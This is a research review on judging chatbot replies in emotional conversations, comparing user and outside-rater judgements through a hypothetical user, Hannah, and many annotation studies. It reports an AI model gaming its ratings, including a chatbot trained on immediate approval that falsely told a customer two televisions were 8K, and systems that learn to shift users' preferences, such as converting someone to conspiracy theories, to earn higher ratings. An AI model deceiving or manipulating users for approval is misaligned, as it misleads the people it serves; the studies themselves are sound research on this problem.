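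Not knowing what happens after the conversation is a different problem, because the rater has to forecast it and the reply can influence that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between foresight value, which is how well a person expects things to turn out after the conversation, and hindsight value, which draws on information about the outcome. Rewarding foresight value gives an assistant an incentive to make people too optimistic. "You're right" may make Hannah more confident that confronting the man will go well, and she rates the reply while she still expects it to. The annotator's forecast doesn't depend on Hannah's mood, but a confident reply can sway it too.

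Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which simulated customers asked a chatbot which of three products to buy. Only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The outcome scored −1 if the customer bought a product that missed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with more points for a lower price. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models were 8K, when none was.

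Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome brought the true score back above zero. However, language models played the customers and raters, and the outcomes were easy to score because a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. Nobody can score the result of a break-up that clearly, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise more than how large it is likely to be for someone like Hannah.

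An annotator who reads all forty turns may notice Hannah's growing certainty and guess that she is about to send a message. That guess will be better than one based on a single exchange, but the annotator still won't know whether she sent it or how the man replied.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Asking Hannah again a month later would reveal some of the later effects her first rating couldn't capture, but the assistant may have changed her standards by then. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study assistants that can alter the preferences people use to judge them. Most training methods treat those preferences as fixed.

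In the simplest example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates the experience at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings total zero after two theories and +100 after three, so a system that adds them up as they come in learns to convert him.

Hannah's preferences could shift in the same way. Early in the evening she might have welcomed being asked whether the lie had another explanation, but by turn 40 she might take the question as a betrayal. If so, each validating reply would make the next one more welcome, and the share of users who prefer validation would rise above 55% as conversations went on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, five of which are easy to apply to her case.

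| Whose judgement counts | What this means for Hannah | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Hannah rates each reply as she reads it | Rewards making her easier to please later |
| The user at the end | Hannah rates the whole evening at one in the morning | Ignores what she wanted before the assistant influenced her |
| The user at the start | Hannah's views early in the evening decide everything | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
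| The user at each moment, with no planning ahead | The assistant seeks approval only for its next reply | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Every version of the user | The assistant does only what all of them would prefer to its doing nothing | May permit almost nothing |

The paper compares ordinary RLHF to both the second and the fourth of these rules. Planning further ahead can reveal delayed costs, such as users losing trust in a service that feeds them clickbait, but it also gives the assistant time to influence people in slower ways and longer to benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the assistant too cautious to be useful.

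A later judgement is therefore evidence, but it isn't conclusive. After a month, Hannah might be glad of the reply because it was right, or because hundreds more messages had persuaded her that it was. She might also regret it, either because she had become wiser or because her former partner had changed her mind.

### What labels based on outcomes could teach

A reward model may be able to account for what tends to happen after a reply, even though it can't see it. The context x can include the whole conversation so far, so the Bradley-Terry formula allows the model to favour validation at turn 2 but not at turn 52. The model could learn warning signs, such as a user who grows more certain without adding new facts, returns to the same accusation or talks about sending a message. To learn them, it would need labels that reflect how similar conversations had turned out. The developer would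 need those outcomes only when collecting the labels, because the trained model would judge replies using only the conversation so far.

Suppose raters who knew the outcomes preferred the guarded reply by 55% to 45% in conversations with these signs. The reward model would score validation 0.20 below the guarded reply, and the same training as before would cut validation in such conversations from 50% to about 12%. Users with a passing complaint could still get validation 88% of the time. Longer transcripts with ordinary labels would not have this effect if raters kept choosing validation at every turn, because the reward model would learn to score validation higher even when the warning signs were present.

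It is hard to decide which replies to blame for a bad outcome. If a developer blamed only the 26th validating reply for Hannah's message to her friends, the assistant could learn to keep validating her until just before the harm occurs. The first 25 replies contributed just as much, but harm did not immediately follow any of them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Outcomes arrive late and companies seldom observe them, whereas approval is available at every turn, so training drifts towards approval. They call for training signals that reward later results, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals.

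One way to assign blame among the replies would be to judge them together. A developer could randomly give some users an assistant that stays guarded throughout a conversation and others one that validates freely, then ask both groups a month later what they did and whether they regret it. Each answer would cover a whole evening's replies, so the developer would get one label instead of the twenty it could have collected with thumbs buttons. Hannah's answer would also depend on how her former partner and her friends reacted, so the developer would need many such conversations to isolate the assistant's effect.

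## Studies in which users and outside readers rated the same conversation

The split in Hannah's case between 70% of users and 40% of annotators was hypothetical, but several research teams have measured real disagreement by asking outsiders to rate conversations that the participants had already rated. Agreement was usually weak. Some of the disagreement reflects a consistent difference between users and outsiders, and some is noise, the random variation in anyone's ratings. A reward model trained on thousands of labels averages out much of the noise but learns any consistent difference.

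### Emotional conversations with chatbots

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started with 1,920 dialogues between crowdworkers and four chatbots. Each participant received an emotion and a description of a situation, then played someone in that situation for six turns. Afterwards they rated qualities such as the chatbot's empathy and likability, and rated the dialogue overall on a three-point scale. The researchers then collected three outside ratings of the same dialogues, keeping conditions as close to the original as they could.

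The outside readers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4 working from detailed instructions. The outside readers also hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

When the researchers compared average scores for whole chatbots, the correlation between participants and outsiders rose to 0.97. Averaging over hundreds of dialogues cancels most of the noise. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.61 and not statistically significant. The outsiders could probably tell a very good chatbot from a very bad one, but they may have ranked chatbots with similar scores differently than the participants did.

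Emotional polarity, meaning whether the scenario was happy or unhappy, significantly affected participants' ratings (F = 43) but not outsiders' (F = 0.9). Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The difference between chatbots was also weaker in the outsiders' ratings, with F falling from 258 to 85, but if noise had weakened the effect of polarity by the same proportion, F would have been about 14, still clearly significant. So the outsiders seem to have missed some of how a conversation's mood changed the participants' experience of it.

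In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 about their own emotional experiences, in dialogues of about 20 messages. Three outsiders rated 50 of these dialogues, and their average scores had a correlation of just 0.14 with how much users had liked the dialogues. For 46 dialogues in which people asked about a factual topic, the correlation was 0.35.

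The samples are too small to establish that emotional conversations are harder to judge from outside. With 50 dialogues, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.14 and 0.40.

On average, outsiders rated the emotional dialogues no more harshly than users did. On a five-point scale, outsiders gave 3.50 for preference and 4.10 for empathy, while users gave 3.47 and 3.87. The comparison is rough because the users' averages cover all 157 emotional dialogues.

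In one conversation, a user said they had been ready to do their taxes, and the chatbot wrongly guessed first that something had come up and then that they were cutting it close. Outside readers rated the similarity between the chatbot's style and the user's at 4.33 on average, while the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed an early mismatch in formality, while the outside readers noticed that the styles later converged. The user may also have given a low rating because they were annoyed at being misunderstood twice.

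### How much of the gap could be noise

Suppose an annotator gives Hannah's conversation 2 out of 3 on Monday but would have given it 3 on Tuesday, for no particular reason. Variation like this lowers a correlation even when users and outsiders have the same underlying opinions. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that is consistent, not random. Random errors in two sets of ratings don't rise and fall together, so they add nothing to the association between the sets, but they do spread out the scores in each. As a result,

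observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other).

The underlying correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is a ceiling on the correlation a study can expect to observe.

The ceiling for the 0.32 result depends on whether Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the three outside ratings. They don't say, but their significance tests have the same degrees of freedom for outsiders as for participants, who gave only one rating per dialogue. This suggests they combined the three ratings into one score.

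The alpha of 0.11 is the reliability of a single outsider's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), which for three outsiders is 0.33 / 1.22 = 0.27. If the participants' ratings contained no noise, the highest observable correlation would be √0.27 = 0.52, and the underlying correlation would be 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62. The participants' ratings must contain some noise, but nobody measured it, because each person rated a dialogue only once.

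| Assumed reliability of participants' ratings | Ceiling | Underlying correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The last row is extreme, but the data do not rule it out. GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 with the participants implies only that the reliability of their ratings was at least 0.59², or 0.35. Noise could therefore account for anywhere between a little under half and all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

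This estimate is fragile because alpha is very low. The underlying correlation in the first row would be 0.49 with an alpha of 0.20 and 0.87 with an alpha of 0.05. The formula also treats lasting differences of taste among the outsiders as noise.

By the same arithmetic, a very large panel of outsiders should reach a correlation of about 0.62 with the participants' ratings, which makes GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 less surprising. GPT-4 may have outperformed three crowdworkers mostly because its ratings were more consistent, rather than because it was better at inferring the participants' views.

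### Users and outsiders compared with pairs of outsiders

Another way to check for noise is to test whether a user and an outsider disagree more than two outsiders do. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) allows this comparison with 400 dialogues of 30 turns each. The students who had the conversations rated them on eight qualities. Crowdworkers, three chatbot developers and other students from the same university then rated many of the same dialogues, using the same instructions.

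| Pair of raters | Alpha for overall quality | Alpha for emotional understanding |
|---|---|---|
| User and crowdworker | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Two crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| User and outside student | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Two outside students | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| User and developer | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Two developers | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Crowdworkers disagreed with users only slightly more than they disagreed with one another. If that held for Hannah's conversation, an annotator's different rating would be weak evidence that taking part had affected hers, since a second annotator might well have differed from the first by almost as much. The gap between the two kinds of disagreement was wider for outside students judging overall quality, but only 37 dialogues had ratings from two of them. These users were also students paid to chat with chatbots older than ChatGPT, and had far less at stake than Hannah.

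The developers agreed closely with one another but often differed most from the other groups on how much the chatbots differed in quality. Finch and colleagues recommend outside raters for more objective qualities, such as whether a chatbot contradicts itself, because the two groups of lay outsiders compared the chatbots most similarly on those qualities. The researchers suggest that users' emotional reactions bias such judgements. That is plausible, but the outsiders' agreement does not show that they were right, because they may have made the same mistake.

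### Gaps that noise among outsiders does not explain

*Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) had much more reliable outside ratings. Japanese participants chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an animated agent while a hidden person chose its lines. Five outsiders watched each recording. Participants answered 18 questions about their rapport with the agent, such as whether the conversation was engrossing or awkward, and the outsiders answered the same questions about the participant.

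Across 155 participants and 13,226 exchanges, the average answers of participants and outsiders correlated at 0.34. This is close to the 0.32 for role-played chatbot dialogues, but noise among the outsiders explains very little of the disagreement here. The reliability of the five outsiders' average was between 0.81 and 0.88, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.93 if the participants' answers contain no noise, and correcting for the outsiders' noise raises 0.34 only to 0.37. For noise to explain all of the disagreement, the participants' reliability would have to be about 0.14, implausibly low for an average of 18 answers.

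The outsiders' answers correlated with participants' at 0.38 on whether the conversation was unsatisfying and 0.35 on whether it was engrossing, but at only 0.13 on whether it was friendly and 0.07 on whether it was cooperative. Komatani and colleagues interpret this to mean that outsiders can partly judge a conversation's content but mostly can't judge its atmosphere.

A single good-or-bad dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' 18 answers and 48% of the variation in the participants'. Averaging five outsiders' answers would make their ratings look simpler, so the true difference is probably smaller. But Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, also found that outsiders' scores on many criteria reflected one overall impression. An annotator who rates "You're right, he was manipulating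 you" separately for comfort and soundness might therefore give much the same score twice, even though the reply could comfort Hannah and still be wrong about the man.

Sixty of the participants also watched their own recordings and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the outsiders' ratings, but this ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. The outsiders disagreed less about participants who described themselves as agreeable, possibly because such people show their feelings more clearly. Some users may be harder to read than others, however careful the annotator is.

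Outsiders can also agree with one another because they all rely on the same visible cues. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people played customers writing to what they thought was a chatbot but was actually a student. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own messages from one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders agreed moderately with one another (alpha = 0.61) but little with the participants (0.21).

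Gratitude is the clearest example. The outsiders were almost unanimous about which messages expressed it (alpha = 0.96), but in 56% of the cases where a participant or an outsider chose that label, only the outsider did. This is probably because "thank you" is easy to spot and often mere politeness. By contrast, only the participant reported fear and relief in more than 70% of cases. If Hannah had replied "Thank you, I needed to hear that", an annotator would surely have noticed the gratitude, but might not have guessed that she was also afraid of what to do next.

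Training explains some of this gap, since only the outsiders had learned the labelling scheme. The labels also describe the customers' emotions, not the quality of the replies, so someone could misread what a user felt and still recognise a bad answer.

### Why users and outsiders disagreed about search

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind individual disagreements. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university sent real questions of their own to 25 others, who used search engines to answer and tried to behave like an AI system. The users rated each reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders did the same, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

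The outsiders' median score matched the user's exactly for 39% of replies and 33% of whole conversations. Many people seemed to confuse the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging them raised the figures to 68% and 62%. The researchers suggest that agreement was slightly lower for whole conversations because they are more complicated to judge.

They then examined 33 conversations in which the user's and outsiders' scores differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower score in 29 of them. Eight of these users thought the answers were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long. Two complained about slow replies, a delay that people reading a transcript don't experience. Others mentioned an aggressive tone or outdated information, and eight gave no reason. Immersed users can be harsher judges than outsiders, at least when they want information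 and aren't particularly hoping to hear that they are right.

Discussion made the outside raters agree with one another far more, but hardly improved their match with the user's grades. At first, their agreement on whole conversations was slightly worse than chance (kappa of −0.13). After they saw one another's scores and discussed them, they agreed almost perfectly (0.96), but still matched the user's exact grade in fewer than 40% of conversations. When two raters had agreed before the discussion and the third had not, the user sided with the dissenter about a third of the time. A developer who discards outlying scores, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, could therefore be discarding the score closest to the user's.

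Chu and colleagues also tested whether ratings of separate replies add up to a judgement of the whole conversation. They compared pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not. The average of the user's own reply ratings identified the better conversation 87% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for outsiders' reply ratings, depending on how the researchers combined them. For short searches, then, a user's ratings of single replies are a good guide to that user's satisfaction with the conversation. But users rated the whole conversation immediately after rating its parts, which would encourage consistent answers, and there is little time for harm to build up in a search for a phone number.

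### Guessing a user's reaction and judging a reply

In several of these studies, outsiders were asked to answer on the user's behalf. In the search study they were told to take the user's perspective, Numaya and colleagues told them to judge as if they were the users, and Komatani and colleagues asked them how much the participant had enjoyed each exchange. A low correlation in such a study means that outsiders guessed the users' ratings poorly. An annotator comparing two replies to Hannah, however, usually has to say which is better, and may choose the guarded one while knowing that she would prefer the other. The disagreement in preference data could therefore be larger or smaller than these correlations suggest.

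The studies also treat the user's rating as the correct answer. If a user overrates a flattering reply and an outsider doesn't, the outsider's score counts as an error. Users gave these ratings during the session or soon after, so the results show how well outsiders predict immediate approval, not whether the approval was deserved.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Hannah's situation. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as money, politics and romantic relationships, drawing on their own lives rather than role-playing. For each exchange, the participants compared the model's reply with a second one, written after the model had learned what they wanted, and a third they wrote themselves.

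In a small pilot with seven of the conversations, three outsiders read the full transcripts and predicted which replies the participants had preferred. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 72%. Reading the full transcripts was evidently not enough for the least accurate outsider to predict the participants' preferences, although seven conversations are too few to show how typical that is.

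Similarly, all eleven language models that the researchers tested were better at describing what the assistant had done than at predicting what the participant had wanted it to do. Their overall scores were lowest on conversations about romantic relationships, though the topic made only a modest difference. Only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six exchanges, while Hannah's had twenty.

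## How far outside raters agree on a single emotional reply

In studies of emotional messages, outside raters have often disagreed about what a reply was doing, which suggests that having no stake in a conversation doesn't by itself help them see a reply more clearly than the user does. Lay raters have had particular trouble with endorsement. Experts have agreed much more closely when they had detailed instructions about what to look for.

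### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) divide emotional support into three kinds of behaviour. Soothing comforts the user, for example by treating their feelings as understandable. Reframing offers another way of looking at what happened, while endorsing agrees with the user's view of it. Each kind covers three narrower behaviours. For each of the nine, a rater decides whether it is present and then grades its strength from 1 to 4.

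Under this rubric, "You're right, he was manipulating you" would count as endorsement because it states the man's motive as fact, like the rubric's level 3 example, "They clearly don't respect you." The lowest level covers replies like "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate", which present the interpretation as the user's own.

The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored 8,930 of the replies. Scores for soothing the user and for endorsing the user's view were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

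Both personas soothed more than the default, the friend by 0.35 standard deviations and the therapist by 0.48. But the friend endorsed more than the default (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more. The friend was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to state as fact a guess about someone's motives or how things would turn out. Venting drew more endorsement than requests for advice. Hannah's message at turn 39 is closer to venting, so she was probably more likely to be told she was right than if she had asked what to do.

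### What lay raters noticed

Chi and colleagues then showed each of 94 American adults one post and its three replies. The raters didn't know which persona had produced which reply, or that a language model had written them. They applied a simplified version of the rubric to each reply and rated how helpful and desirable it was. Two annotators from a university counselling programme separately coded 60 of the same 90 replies.

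| Behaviour | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | Cases marked by both experts that most lay raters caught | Cases ruled out by both experts that most lay raters also ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

The 60% detection rate for endorsement is 18 cases out of 30, and one reply could supply up to three cases because the researchers counted each narrower behaviour separately. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. That range includes the 67% for reframing, so the detection rates alone don't show that endorsement is harder to spot. The reliability figures are better evidence, although their margins of error also overlap slightly.

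The lay raters' average endorsement ratings agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This suggests that the lay raters were detecting something real, but it doesn't mean that a single lay rater is as good as an expert, because averages are steadier than individual ratings.

The three personas received similar helpfulness ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default scored 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluation by preference. A developer who compared only these scores would not learn that one persona endorsed users' accounts more often.

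But raters may still care about endorsement despite this result. The friend and the therapist differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in how much they endorsed, and other differences between them could have offset the effect. The data are also compatible with the friend scoring about a quarter of a point higher, which could still matter because training can amplify a small preference.

Despite the paper's title, these raters were calm strangers reading the first reply to someone else's post, not the users themselves. The study shows that detachment didn't make endorsement easy to see, but it doesn't show what a person in distress would notice. Nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts, so the study doesn't show that endorsement harmed anyone. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly.

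Lay outsiders can recognise agreement and flattery when the contrast is strong. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and judge the chatbot. In two of the three studies, with 586 readers, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. Readers rated the flattering chatbots as more sycophantic, by 2.32 standard deviations in one study and 1.57 in the other. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than one of a challenging chatbot about 95% and 87% of the time, respectively.

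The finished scale has eight questions covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less. Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust, and readers who noticed more of it also tended to find the chatbot more empathetic (r = 0.34 in both studies). An outsider may therefore notice that an assistant is agreeing uncritically without thinking any worse of it.

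The scale's alpha of 0.83 to 0.86 measures how consistently each reader answered the eight questions, not how much readers agreed with one another. Rehani and colleagues caution that they studied only third-person judgements. They suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to the person receiving it, who may see the agreement as appropriate.

### Three psychiatrists, three outlooks

The two counselling annotators' agreement on endorsement was 0.40, which suggests that training doesn't remove the difficulty, though with 60 replies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested more experienced experts on more replies. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders.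 After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the reply acknowledged the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.204 for empathy and 0.186 for severity of potential harm. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

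Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. The psychiatrists' scores had an average deviation of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The deviation was marginally higher still for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so the psychiatrists disagreed about every kind of case and somewhat more about the most serious ones.

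In interviews afterwards, the raters described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was content if it was safe but limited. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would lead the person to close the chat and not try again. The psychiatrist with the strictest ratings stressed culture and how little an assistant knows about the user's circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only to replies with an explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional.

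Few replies did so, and the strict psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 for boundaries. The strict psychiatrist also gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the safety-focused psychiatrist gave a 4.

The safety-focused psychiatrist might ask whether the reply to Hannah made her more likely to confront the man. The psychiatrist who worried about coldness might value the reply for keeping her talking. The strict psychiatrist might object that the assistant couldn't have known what the man intended. All of these are reasonable considerations, and a rater who gives a single score combines them without stating how much weight each one gets.

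### Why 77% agreement can be worse than it sounds

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports agreement that looks much higher. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations, and they reached the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71% to 77% of the time. Percent agreement and ICC are different measures, so 77% compared with an ICC of 0.2 does not mean that OpenAI's clinicians agreed nearly four times as well.

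Percentage agreement includes matches that would occur by chance. Suppose two clinicians each call 95 out of 100 replies desirable and flag five as undesirable, but never flag the same one. They agree on 90% of the replies, yet they have no agreement at all about which ones are dangerous. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is slightly below zero. Interpreting OpenAI's percentages therefore requires knowing how many replies the clinicians called desirable, which OpenAI doesn't report.

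| Share of replies each clinician calls desirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI selected difficult conversations for these tests, so the share may have been closer to half than to 80%. It describes the reliability as only "fair".

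Unlike a percentage, an ICC is also a share of the variation in scores, so it falls when the replies are all much alike. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave an average of 4.73 out of 5 for severity of harm, which leaves little room for variation. The version of the ICC they used also treats one rater being consistently stricter than another as disagreement. And a five-point scale gives raters more chances to differ than a choice between desirable and undesirable. We can't tell from the published figures whether the two studies found fairly similar levels of agreement or quite different ones.

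### What detailed instructions can achieve

Agreement is not always low, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns between a chatbot and a user. In most of them, the user showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a 30-item form. For example, they judged whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when one was needed.

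Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating in 83% of comparisons, only a little above OpenAI's top figure of 77%. But these clinicians used all four available categories fairly often, so they would have matched by chance only about 28% of the time. With two equally common categories, the same 83% would have given a chance-corrected figure of 0.66.

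The difference from the three psychiatrists may not be due to the instructions alone, because Bentley and colleagues used whole conversations and all of their clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. The clinicians also received feedback between batches. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (27.5% of disagreements).

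Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, also found that raters agree more when asked about things they can point to. Three communication experts judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The median kappa between experts was 0.76 on whether the supporter tried to explore the person's experiences, since questions are easy to spot, but only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences.

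A more specific rubric would probably have helped the three psychiatrists agree too. If the criterion for boundaries had been "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", they would surely have agreed almost every time. But agreeing that a reply to Hannah contains no such statement doesn't settle whether it needed one, so whoever writes the rubric has to decide part of what the raters would otherwise dispute.

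Experts can also agree with one another and still misjudge how a message felt to the person who received it. In one of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had sought support rated six qualities, such as how understood they felt. The experts' average kappa with one another on this dataset was 0.60, but their median agreement with the recipients was 0.11. Untrained crowdworkers agreed more with the recipients, at 0.33.

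Kumar and colleagues warn that this may only mean that recipients and crowdworkers were both generous. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 qualities in the study. They also overlooked faults. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. If the reply to Hannah were warm but careless, an expert would be more likely to catch the carelessness, and a lay annotator might be better at predicting that she would like it.

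### Noise or a difference in values

A developer who averages ratings treats disagreement as noise. If it is noise, adding raters will solve the problem, although it may take many. One lay rater's judgement of endorsement has a reliability of 0.08. By the standard formula, an average of three raters would have a reliability of 0.21, and reaching 0.80 would take 46 raters per reply, whereas NVIDIA used three to five per comparison.

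Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because people aren't very consistent with themselves. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. The students scored each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same replies side by side. Two students gave the same side-by-side verdict 59% of the time, and a single student's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 between students and 0.50 between one student's two verdicts.

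Students agreed with each other about as much when comparing replies as when scoring them, so the study doesn't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. However, the two formats divided students on largely different items. The overlap between the most contested items in each format was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the items were the same. If fixed values had caused most of the disagreement, the same replies should have divided students both times.

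Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats measure related but different things. Inconsistent annotation could also explain much of the result, but nobody repeated the same task, so the study can't separate the two explanations. The data also covered general requests and did not focus on emotional support. When the researchers used small language models as annotators instead, the models' labels agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the students' labels. Replacing people with models can therefore raise agreement without bringing the labels closer to what people think.

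The psychiatrists' scores are the best evidence that raters differ in their values. Random error would push the scores apart in both directions about equally often, but the most lenient psychiatrist scored a reply higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The strictest psychiatrist could also state and explain the rule behind the low scores for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise none of the experts would endorse, and recommend methods that preserve the disagreement.

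Consistent strictness matters less for preference pairs than for scores. A psychiatrist who marks every reply two points lower than a colleague will still prefer the same reply in every pair. The labels change only when raters rank the replies differently. Suppose Hannah could have received either a warm reply or a slightly cooler one with a reminder that the assistant was not a professional. The psychiatrist who worried about coldness might choose the warm reply, and the strict one might choose the cooler reply. Hiring a hundred more psychiatrists would measure more precisely how many hold each view, but it would not show which view was right, and the label would depend on whom the developer had recruited.

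The study by Jafari and colleagues doesn't establish how often the order would change, since the psychiatrists never compared two replies directly. They also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. They explained their priorities only after finishing the ratings, so their explanations may be tidier than the reasoning they actually used.

Some of the disagreement may come from raters imagining different recipients, rather than from noise or different values. The psychiatrist who worried about coldness pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." Given only turns 39 and 40, one psychiatrist might picture Hannah as a woman escaping a controlling partner, and another as someone talking herself into a grievance. They could want the same things for each of those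 women and still give the reply opposite ratings.

To separate these causes, a developer could have the same raters score the excerpt again after a few weeks, then once more after reading Hannah's first 38 turns. Changes in each rater's own scores the first time they repeated the task would show how much was noise. If the raters moved closer together after reading the earlier turns, they had probably been imagining different people. Any stable disagreement that remained after both steps would be much better evidence of a difference in values than a low reliability score is.

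## Experiments that change how much the rater knows

If the three psychiatrists disagreed partly because they pictured different people, one remedy is to tell raters who was asking. Several teams have run experiments that change only what the rater knows, which may be the user's circumstances, the earlier messages or the user's next message. The rater remains an outsider with no stake in the conversation.

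Information about the user matters most for context-dependent harm, which is harm a reply would do to one user but not another because their circumstances differ. Even experts cannot detect it from the reply alone.

### The same advice for different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was about the best way to deal with feeling isolated and anxious. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile contained 14 facts, such as age, income, health and social network. The most vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse.

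OpenAI's language model o3 rated the likelihood and severity of any harm and the quality of the reply's safeguards, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the same replies once without any profile and again for particular clients. The table shows the scores averaged over the three assistants.

| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
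|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0 | 4.9 |
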